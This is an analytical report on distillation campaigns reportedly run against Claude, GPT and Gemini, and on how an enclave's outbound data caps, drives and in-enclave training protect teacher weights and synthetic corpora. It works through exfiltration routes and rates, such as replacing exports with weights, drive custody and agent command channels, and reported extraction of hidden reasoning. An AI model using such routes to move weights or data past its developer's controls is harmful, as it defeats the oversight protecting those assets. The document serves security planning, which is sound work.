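Anyone with an account can buy text in which a strong model solves problems. In 2026, American developers and US agencies accused Chinese companies of collecting this text in bulk, against the sellers' terms, to train competing models. If the accusations are accurate, these campaigns are the largest test so far of how much an outsider can gain from a model's outputs without access to its weights. They are a poor experiment, though, because the accusers could count the requests but could not see how the companies used the answers.

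### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. An exchange is presumably one request and the model's answer. Most of the traffic concerned coding, tool use and work as an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

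*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added. Anthropic believes Alibaba used the data to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

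The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

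OpenAI described a much smaller campaign at the end of September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators were trying to get the model's protected reasoning, the working record that OpenAI withholds from customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence. Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

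All of these counts come from the companies that say they were wronged. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

### From exchanges to bytes

None of the accusers has said how much text the exchanges contained, so the table uses an assumed range of 1,000 to 5,000 output tokens per exchange, at four bytes per token. It compares the total size of that text with the 2 TB example model.

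| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Text | Share of 2 TB of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, reported in February | over 16 million | 64 to 320 GB | 3% to 16% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 1.6 to 8 GB | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 0.6 to 3 TB | 30% to 150% |
| Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 92 to 460 GB | 5% to 23% |
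| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 14 to 68 GB | 0.7% to 3.4% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 48 to 242 GB | 2% to 12% |

The estimated volume depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that basis, the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 0.6 to 1.6 TB, and Alibaba's would have produced 6 to 15 TB. The assumed length is probably too high for agents, which send a new request after every command they run. A task with 10,000 tokens of output may be spread over dozens of exchanges with a few hundred tokens each.

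Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of the models that Alibaba used as teachers. A discussion in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, on the forum LessWrong, puts 2.8 trillion parameters near the upper end of plausible sizes for Claude Opus. Kimi K3 is that size and takes up 1.56 TB in its four-bit format. So the text Alibaba collected may take up about as much storage as the model that wrote it.

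All of this text went out through Anthropic's ordinary service for customers. If each exchange was 5,000 tokens, the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign would come to 60 GB, which would fit under a cap of 100 GB a day. That is less than 2% of the 3.5 TB of text that OpenAI was probably sending software developers each day in October 2025. A cap high enough to serve customers can't stop a customer from saving the answers. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around developers' defences for their weights because it never needs the weights.

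Not every exchange becomes a training example. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges over ten days in June went into cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Lambert says that developers who use distillation often spend many tokens to process and refine a small amount of good data.

The counts leave out other data. Resellers log the conversations of ordinary paying users and sell the logs to AI companies, which Uren calls "a happy by-product" of the trade. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on such logs. A developer looking for suspicious requests would find none in these conversations, because they came from real users with real questions.

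### How much the rival models owe to distillation

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". They say it has shortened development and cut training costs, and they call DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. They also say, for example, that data from Claude Fable 5 went into Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o into the earlier Kimi K2. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

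The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped them. The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain some of the entries.

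The scale is also less impressive next to pretraining. At 5,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain 755 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 20 trillion NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Alibaba's models must have got most of their general knowledge and language ability elsewhere. For post-training, however, 755 billion tokens is very large, about 38 times the 20 billion that Lambert gives for Olmo 3's dataset of worked examples.

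Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to meaningfully improve their post-training. He still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor for any of them. Working out how to use another model's answers in training is a research problem, and the wrong teacher can make a student worse. The best models also need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts, so another model's text can't replace them.

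The argument from reinforcement learning is strong, but a teacher can still contribute by writing the problems the student attempts and grading the attempts. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude for both and that Xiaomi used it to judge answers. Lambert was also writing in February, when the largest reported campaign was less than a tenth the size of the one Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba.

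Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, noted that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges in the February figures than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models were among the strongest in China. He suggested that its distillation might be no more than what every AI company does. Two months later, Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Those exchanges came too late to explain the models DeepSeek had already released, but they make it harder to argue that the company distills very little.

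The accused companies have said little publicly about how much distillation contributed to their models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In their technical reports, the companies give most of the credit to their own training. DeepSeek, for example, attributes R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning.

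On release, Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The result suggests that K3 did more than imitate its teachers, since a model that only imitated them would be unlikely to beat them. But it doesn't rule out that K3 benefited from distillation, because a distilled model can overtake its teacher with further training of its own. K3 also trailed Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP gives K3 158 points and Fable 5 163.

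The history of that index doesn't show how much distillation helped. By SCSP's approximate readings, the best Chinese models were 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap was smallest well before the largest reported distillation campaigns. But it might have grown much wider without distillation, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate a company's own progress from what it took.

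On this evidence, "core" is too strong a word. Another model's answers can't supply a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters or the software to run reinforcement learning on it. But the answers were probably quite useful to Alibaba, which sent up to 3 million requests a day and quickly moved the traffic to other accounts when Anthropic banned one set. Distillation probably contributed most to agent work and coding, where the campaigns concentrated and where student models in experiments have made large gains from small datasets. If 50 exchanges make up one finished task, Alibaba collected about 3 million tasks, thirty times as many as Raoof and colleagues used to nearly double a student model's average score on agent benchmarks.

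A direct test of how much the collected data helps would train two copies of one base model, one with the data and one without. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure the data's contribution before Congress restricts distillation further. Until someone runs such a test, the campaigns are better evidence that outsiders can collect this much text than of how much they gain from it.

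### A thief with the weights and a distiller with the answers

Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, whereas a distiller has to train another model on its outputs. The original model remains "a black box" to the distiller, in Sokhansanj's words.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation through public access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | every ability of the model | abilities that the collected answers demonstrate, as far as the student can learn them |
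| Time to a working model | days, once the copy is complete | weeks or months of collecting, then training |
| Training cost | none | a good base model, the answers and the training run |
| Freedom to modify | complete | complete for the student, none for the teacher |
| Continued access | not needed | needed for as long as collection lasts |

Stolen weights also need more hardware than a distilled model. Holding 2 TB of weights in memory takes at least 25 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or seven if the thief first rounds 16-bit weights to Kimi K3's format. A distilled student with 32 billion parameters fits on one H100. The difference would hardly matter to a large company, but it could determine what a small criminal group can use.

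Buying a model's answers costs little compared with frontier training. At $25 per million output tokens, for example, the text in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost between $4 million and $19 million, plus the provider's charge for input tokens. Uren reports that Chinese users of resold access pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The larger expense is everything else needed to build the student model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a distilled model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available for training.

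Neither theft nor distillation preserves the original safeguards for long. A stolen model still refuses dangerous requests at first, but the thief can train it to stop refusing, and any separate classifiers that screened its conversations stay with the developer. A distilled student may never learn to refuse. Someone with the stolen weights can also study the model's internals or read its full logits, which public access does not allow.

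A thief who has the weights can also distill from them, using the stolen model to generate any training set, including its complete reasoning, and no one can cut off the thief's access. For a single model, losing the weights is almost always worse than losing a sample of its outputs. The difference is greatest when the thief has no strong model to use as a student, or when the developer refuses to sell access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

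Anthropic argues that a distilled model can gain some of those abilities anyway. In its research, distillation from a frontier model helped a student develop dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The suggested reason is that better general reasoning helps with almost everything. This is plausible where the student already knows the facts. Where it doesn't, the laboratory results are less worrying, because students trained on large reasoning datasets still did badly on specialist knowledge.

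Losing outputs can be worse than losing weights if the loss continues. A stolen copy of the weights doesn't improve unless the thief trains it, and it may be well behind the best models within a year. A distiller who keeps access can learn from every new release, as MiniMax did within a day. However, the developer can end that access by closing accounts or withdrawing the model, which wouldn't affect weights that somebody has already copied. Uren thinks the export controls that briefly took Fable and Mythos off the market in June would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of them, but only by cutting off all other users too.

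Losing outputs can also be worse than losing weights when the outputs contain more than one model's work. Suppose a developer combines solutions from three strong models, has experts correct them and keeps only those that pass its private tests. A rival with a good base model might prefer that collection to the weights of any one of the three. A training set for a small student model may also be worth more than the weights to a thief who can't afford the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters.

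### What an internal corpus adds

The outsiders in these campaigns saw only what the public service returned. A developer generating data for its own student models has no reason to withhold anything, so a thief who copies that data gets better material than any customer can collect.

The best evidence concerns reasoning traces, which OpenAI shows to customers only as summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which a teacher model about as strong as GPT-6 Astra worked on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the full traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark. The scores below are for the largest reasoning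 budget, about 520,000 tokens, and come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

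Full traces were clearly better here, and students trained on defensive work became better at attacks. But the advantage of full traces depended on giving the student a large token budget for reasoning. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private, used a single student model and says it will try others.

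Customers can get some of the data that insiders have. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, but in September both OpenAI and Anthropic described campaigns to obtain it, and Anthropic said that some had succeeded. But those outsiders had to recover each trace separately and then clean up the results. Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through a cleaning step in ten days. An internal corpus can contain complete traces in a consistent format, along with the teacher's probabilities for each token, which Lambert notes customers of a closed model can't get.

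A developer also chooses problems that target its student model's weaknesses, checks the answers against private tests and can discard the failures. Its internal corpus may therefore improve a model more per gigabyte than any dataset an outsider could assemble. The corpus also doesn't contain deliberately degraded answers, which the three agencies recommend giving to suspected distillers. It may include text that the public service would refuse to write, such as the prohibited requests and answers in the training data for Anthropic's classifiers. A dataset like that is tiny compared with the weights, but losing it could do more harm than losing a terabyte of rewritten web pages.

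Stolen outputs differ most from public access when the model is unreleased. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Outsiders also can't query a model that its developer keeps for internal use, so the data it generates for other models may be their only chance to distill it. Once that data leaves the enclave for the machines that train the student model, the enclave's cap no longer limits how fast a thief can copy it.

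## Training the student inside the enclave, or moving the data out another way

A developer can avoid exporting a corpus by training the student inside the enclave with its teacher, or can shrink the export by having a less sensitive model write most of the text outside the enclave. If the whole corpus must leave, it can go over the capped link or on a drive. In the running example, the teacher's weights are 2 TB, the cap is 100 GB a day, and the corpus has a trillion tokens, or 4 TB of plain text. This section also assumes that the student has 8 billion parameters.

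### Sending the corpus over the capped link

At 100 GB a day, the corpus takes 40 days to leave as plain text, or about 4 days if the developer compresses it to a tenth of its size, about 400 GB. If the boundary device closes the link after 400 GB, an intruder who replaced the whole export with stolen weights would get a fifth of them, or about 70% of a copy rounded to Kimi K3's four-bit format.

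Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs inside the enclave so that less data has to leave it. Their examples include removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results, and extracting only the necessary information. This works well for answers that will be read once, but a training set is harder to trim because the student may learn from the parts that look dispensable.

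An experiment with agents shows how large the loss can be. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 8,100 records of DeepSeek-V3.2 solving problems at the command line. The student scored 20.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they excluded from the training signal the turns in which the teacher looked at files and directories, the score fell to 13.8%. Excluding only about one turn in nine lowered the score by 1.5 points if they chose the turns at random, and by 3.4 points if they chose turns in which the teacher inspected something it was about to use or change. Anyone shortening these records to save bandwidth would be tempted to delete the inspection commands, since they change nothing on the machine.

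Some trimming does not seem to harm the student. The same experimenters had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each of 1,100 hard tasks five times, and compared students trained on the shortest and the longest successful attempts. The shortest had 27% fewer turns and produced a slightly better 32-billion-parameter student (13.9% against 12.7%). The longer records contained more errors, and the student gained nothing from them, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns against keeping only clean successes because a mistake followed by its correction can teach a student how to recover. A developer could let the teacher make several attempts inside the enclave and export the shortest one that works.

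Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models in the wider network would carry out. A plan of 5,000 tokens takes up 20 kilobytes, so five million would fit under the daily cap. But a plan may be worth more to a rival than the data it leads to. RAND estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year, and warns that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work.

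A thief who copies the exported corpus can use it more than once. Anshumann and colleagues see an advantage in saving teacher outputs, because the expensive teacher runs only once and the outputs can then train smaller models of various sizes. A thief gets the same advantage, and can filter the corpus or mix it with other data to suit whatever base model is available.

### Encrypted drives

Thiergart and colleagues require transfers above the enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They introduce the rule while discussing links between enclaves, but the wording covers any transfer. For a corpus this size, physical media is much faster than the network. Copying all 4 TB to a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second would take a little over two hours, and handling and transport would take up most of the delivery time.

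The drive could also hold two copies of the teacher's weights. Sending one such drive every ten days moves an average of 400 GB a day, four times the cap, so the guarantee of W / r days no longer holds. The developer now depends on the people and machines that fill, carry and read the drives.

Encrypting the drive protects the data if someone steals it in transit. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the machine that fills the drive from writing weights to it in place of the documents. That intruder would still need an accomplice, or a second compromised machine, to decrypt the weights at the other end and get them out of the air-gapped network there. Stealing weights by drive therefore takes more steps than stealing them over a fast cable, and every attempt requires a physical drive that guards can count.

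In the strictest design from Redwood Research, nothing leaves the data centre except staff. They work in groups of five that watch one another, and guards search them on the way out. Regularly sending drives out would be a large exception to that rule. Greenblatt accepted one physical transfer, moving finished weights from a training site to a separate site that runs the model, but that might happen only a few times a year. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people in the secured areas at all times. For the drives, they ask only for "appropriate physical safeguards", so a developer would have to design its own custody procedure.

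The size of the drive can partly cap how much data leaves. If the developer compresses the corpus to 400 GB and uses a 500 GB drive, even the 0.56 TB version of the weights won't fit, but a second delivery could carry the rest.

Moving data by drive doesn't suit on-policy distillation, because the teacher must repeatedly score the student's latest outputs. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with training across several sites. They mention, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day, and they list the whole question as open.

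### Training and using the student inside

The first bandwidth-saving method in the draft standard is to put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The corpus then never crosses the boundary, and the developer can train the student on teacher outputs that are far too large to export, such as full logits.

DeepSeek already trains students in roughly this way, for efficiency rather than security. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a central storage system holds the weights of any number of teachers, each possibly with trillions of parameters, and the training system loads them as needed. If an enclave boundary separated teacher and student, DeepSeek would have to export the teachers' hidden states, at thousands of bytes per token.

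Training a small student adds little to the size of the enclave. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100, about 140 GPUs would finish in ten days. A 70-billion-parameter teacher would need about 3,800 GPUs to generate the corpus in the same time. A large student that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would need another 3,500 GPUs, nearly doubling the size of the enclave.

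Agents are harder to train inside the enclave because they learn by running code that nobody has reviewed. Under the draft standard, an enclave runs only tested and signed software, while AI models run their experiments in confined environments in the wider network. A student agent in the enclave would have to send its commands out and get the results back. This needs little bandwidth, since a million attempts of seven turns each, with 500 bytes of commands per turn, come to 3.5 GB, though agents that write whole files through the command line would send several times more. But every command goes from the enclave to a machine that runs whatever it receives, which gives an intruder a convenient but slow way to get data out.

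This arrangement works only while the student stays inside the enclave. It suits a model that monitors other models or helps with internal research. If customers use the student, its answers have to leave. A popular small model that wrote 1 TB of text a day would need a cap on outgoing data of at least 1 TB a day, and the teacher's weights could then leave in two days. The developer would do better to run the student outside the enclave, which would mean exporting it.

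If neither the corpus nor the student leaves the enclave, the cap can fall to whatever the remaining work requires. At 10 GB a day, the teacher's weights would take 200 days to leave. The student is much less safe because it is only 16 GB, which an intruder could take in under two days at that rate, or in 16 days at 1 GB a day. Greenblatt considered an intruder who uses the developer's own GPUs to distill the big model into a smaller one that is easier to steal, and thought this would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time. If the developer keeps a finished student in the enclave, the intruder can skip that step.

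### What a larger enclave costs

The signing rule slows research as well as agents. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding environments in enclaves. Distillation research involves much trial and error; Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to build one reasoning dataset. Many of these experiments change only the data or a few settings, which might not count as new code. But a new way of comparing teacher and student would count, and a researcher used to trying one in an afternoon might wait days for approval.

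Each additional program or person with access also gives an attacker another way in. Redwood Research proposes a middle zone to address this. The weights sit in an inner data centre, approved researchers work on servers in an adjoining one, and both are limited in how much data they can send further out. Much research data never needs to leave a local network, so a researcher in the middle zone could work through a large corpus without sending it past the outer limit. But the inner limit would have to be high enough to let the corpus into the middle zone, so the arrangement protects the corpus better than it protects the weights from an intruder who controls both zones.

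GPUs inside an enclave also cost more than ordinary ones. Thiergart and colleagues want them to have tamper protection, encrypted connections between chips, and memory that the host computer can't read. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs don't account for a physical attacker. Closing those gaps takes chip makers years. Every GPU moved into the enclave to train students needs the same features, while an ordinary GPU could do that work outside.

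The enclave also has to fit in one building, while large developers are spreading their work over several. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that joins data centres in different states and supports both OpenAI's work and Microsoft's own. Microsoft built its second site far from the first because limits on land and power forced it to divide the work. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says that training these models takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". A developer with spare GPUs in Atlanta could use them for a student whose teacher is in a Wisconsin enclave only by sending data over the capped link or on drives. The 140 GPUs in the example would fit in almost any building, but several thousand might not.

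### Exporting the student's weights

The developer could train the student inside the enclave and then move it out to wherever people will use it. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter student takes up 16 GB and would cross the boundary in less than four hours. The corpus that trained it is 250 times as large, or 25 times as large after compression. Larger students would take longer, but most would still leave within days.

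| Student's parameters | Size at 16 bits | Time at 100 GB a day | Size in Kimi K3's format | Time at 100 GB a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 3.8 hours | 4.5 GB | 1.1 hours |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 15 hours | 18 GB | 4.3 hours |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 34 hours | 39 GB | 9.4 hours |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 8 days | 224 GB | 2.2 days |

Above 200 billion parameters at 16 bits, the student is bigger than the compressed corpus, and exporting the data becomes the faster choice.

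Exporting only a small student protects the teacher's weights very well. An intruder who replaced all 16 GB of the student with pieces of the teacher would get 0.8% of the teacher, or about 3% if the weights were rounded first. Carrying out the full 2 TB would take 125 such exports, or about ten years for a developer that ships one new student a month.

The cap barely protects the student. The minimum theft time is W × T / D, where W is the size of the weights to protect and D is the amount of data that has to leave in T days. The student is both, so W equals D, and the cap can't guarantee that a thief needs longer than the T days the developer allows for delivery. Slowing the theft of a 16 GB student to 100 days would require a cap of 160 megabytes a day, and the developer's own delivery would then take 100 days too.

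The thief also gets the distilled ability in finished form. The student needs no further training and runs straight away on a single GPU.

Small models can be surprisingly good teachers, so a thief who steals the student may not lose much by missing the corpus, even though the corpus could train a larger model. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each set of solutions, and averaged each student's results over four mathematics tests.

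| Student | Taught by DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Taught by Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.6 | 33.3 |

The small teacher did better than R1 with three of the students and about as well with the other two. A thief with a good 4-billion-parameter reasoning model may therefore be able to write a mathematics corpus as useful as one from a model 168 times its size. The result depends on the small model having mastered the subject, because a student that had learned only part of what its teacher knows would pass on less. The small teacher scored 87.3 on the same tests, close to R1's 91.1.

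Whether the student may leave the enclave depends on how the developer classifies it. The draft standard protects "covered models", which are models that pass capability thresholds the organisation sets. The standard doesn't specify how to treat a small student that learned a dangerous skill from a covered teacher. A threshold based on size or computing power would miss such a student, so the developer has to test what it can do before approving the export.

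### Letting an outside model write the bulk of the data

A less sensitive model outside the enclave can write most of the corpus, so the protected model supplies only the material that needs it. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues measured for SmolLM2, about 126 GPUs would write a trillion tokens in ten days, and none of that text would count against the cap. If the protected model contributes a set as large as NVIDIA's 160 GB of competition mathematics, that set would take 1.6 days to leave as plain text, or about four hours if compressed to a tenth of its size.

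Most of the evidence suggests that a weaker model can rewrite web pages into training data about as well as a stronger one. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, the largest student gained 2.46 points when the writer grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but only 0.21 more when the writer grew to 12 billion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) extends the comparison to larger writers. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote better text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version did no better when it turned pages into questions and answers, and consistently worse when it rewrote them as high-quality prose. The students in these studies were small and trained on at most 21 billion tokens, so the writer's size might still matter for a frontier student.

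The writer model's instructions mattered more than its size. With the same 1-billion-parameter writer, Niklaus and colleagues found that students averaged 15.31 when it turned pages into worked mathematics problems and 11.81 when it extracted the knowledge in them. Students trained on ordinary web text from a good public collection scored 13.77. A prompt takes up a few hundred bytes, so a protected model that found a better one could improve a trillion tokens without using much of the cap. This would be a modest version of sending out plans instead of data.

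A small model can rewrite text easily because the source page supplies the facts. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic pretraining data, contrasts this with open-ended generation, where the model has to supply the knowledge and the quality of the text depends heavily on the model's size. A model outside the enclave that is weak at chemistry can therefore be used to rephrase a chemistry textbook, but probably shouldn't be used to write one.

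*Ministral 3* (2026) reports a similar split between stages of training. Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for pretraining the small Ministral 3 models than the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, the students benefited from a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3.1. This suits an enclave well, since post-training data is smaller than pretraining data and fits easily under a cap on outgoing data.

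Even in post-training, a model's own scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. In experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 39.3%. But a 32-billion-parameter student scored 20.6% when trained on DeepSeek's attempts at tasks and 15.5% when trained on Claude's. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek's habit of checking its environment before acting. It inspected the relevant file or directory before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude, which tended to go straight to the solution. Training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek even produced a slightly better student than training on 8,100 successful ones by Claude.

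That comparison leaves out the main reason to use a protected model, which is that it can solve tasks that outside models can't. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. Other results are also more favorable to large teachers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters produced students as good as or better than those of a 9-billion-parameter version on four of five reasoning tasks.

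A student can also learn something from a teacher no better than itself. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a coding student that solved 195 of 688 software tasks before training and 208 after training with a teacher that solved 192. Some of this gain of under two percentage points may have come from the reinforcement learning that followed the teacher's examples. With a stronger teacher and a slightly larger set of tasks, the student solved 65 new tasks but no longer solved 44 that it had solved before, a net gain of about three points.

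A developer can test candidates for the outside job without training a student on each. Yang, Lai and colleagues propose running the student over a sample of a teacher's solutions and computing

RSR = (sum of token ranks) / (sum of token surprisals).

A token's rank is its place in the student's list of predictions, with 1 for the most likely, and its surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it. A low ratio of rank to surprisal means that the student gave the text's tokens low probabilities but still ranked them high among its predictions. Across the 11 teachers and five students, this ratio predicted the students' later scores with an average correlation of 0.86. The developer could also copy the student into the enclave, compute the ratio there, and export only the solutions that suit the student best.

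Almost everything a thief could gain from this arrangement comes from the small export. The outside model may already be public, and a rival could produce its rewritten pages for the price of the GPUs. The small export holds the hard material. To create it, the developer picked out the work that only its best model could do and put it in one compact file.

### What developers disclose about location

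Developers publish very little about where they generate synthetic data, though they often describe its contents. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), one of the more specific sources, lists synthetic data generation among the workloads that the company's dedicated network can distribute between sites. Microsoft doesn't say which models generate the data or whether their students train in the same building.

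Google says in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that models of Flash size and below learn by distillation from a larger teacher. To save space, it stores only k of the teacher's probabilities for each token, which still multiplies the storage by k. Google doesn't say what k is or where it stores the data. At six bytes per entry, even a k of 10 would mean 60 TB for a trillion tokens, which would take 600 days to move out of the cluster at 100 GB a day. A company that distills this way could hardly put a tight cap on the data moving from the teacher to the student.

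No leading developer has said publicly whether its student models train inside the boundary that protects their teachers' weights. Nor has any published how much training data crosses such a boundary, so outsiders can't tell which of the five arrangements is most common.

### The five arrangements compared

The times assume a cap of 100 GB a day and, where the text is compressed, a tenth of its original size.

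| Arrangement | What leaves the enclave | Time to leave | What a thief could gain | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus over the capped link | 4 TB of text, or 400 GB compressed | 40 days, or 4 days | the corpus, which can train students of many sizes | waiting, or a higher cap |
| Corpus on encrypted drives | the same text on a drive | about 2 hours to fill the drive, plus transport | the corpus, and the teacher's weights if custody fails | secure handling of every drive |
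| Student trained and used inside | the student's answers or commands | no wait for the corpus | the answers; for an intruder inside, the student in under 4 hours | more GPUs, software and staff in one protected building, and slower research |
| Student trained inside, weights exported | 16 GB of weights | under 4 hours | a finished model that can also teach others | the same during training, plus a student that the cap can't protect |
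| Outside model writes the bulk | hard material only, such as 160 GB of mathematics | 1.6 days, or 4 hours compressed | the protected model's most valuable work in a compact file | weaker data wherever the outside model lacks knowledge or skill |

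## Controls that do not depend on volume

In the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, the thousand reasoning traces that nearly doubled a student model's score on a hard mathematics exam took up 19 MB. Under a cap of 100 MB a day, 2 TB of weights would take almost 55 years to leave an enclave, but those traces would take under five hours. To protect data like this, a developer has to control who can read it and what may leave, and try to limit or trace what a thief does with it.

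### Treating the corpus as a protected asset

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want to keep all critical assets confidential, including a model's outputs, but most of their detailed controls concern weights. Their rules for buildings, for instance, apply to "SL5-protected information", which they define as covered models and secrets. They don't say whether a training corpus counts as a secret, so a developer has to work out how to handle one after it leaves the enclave.

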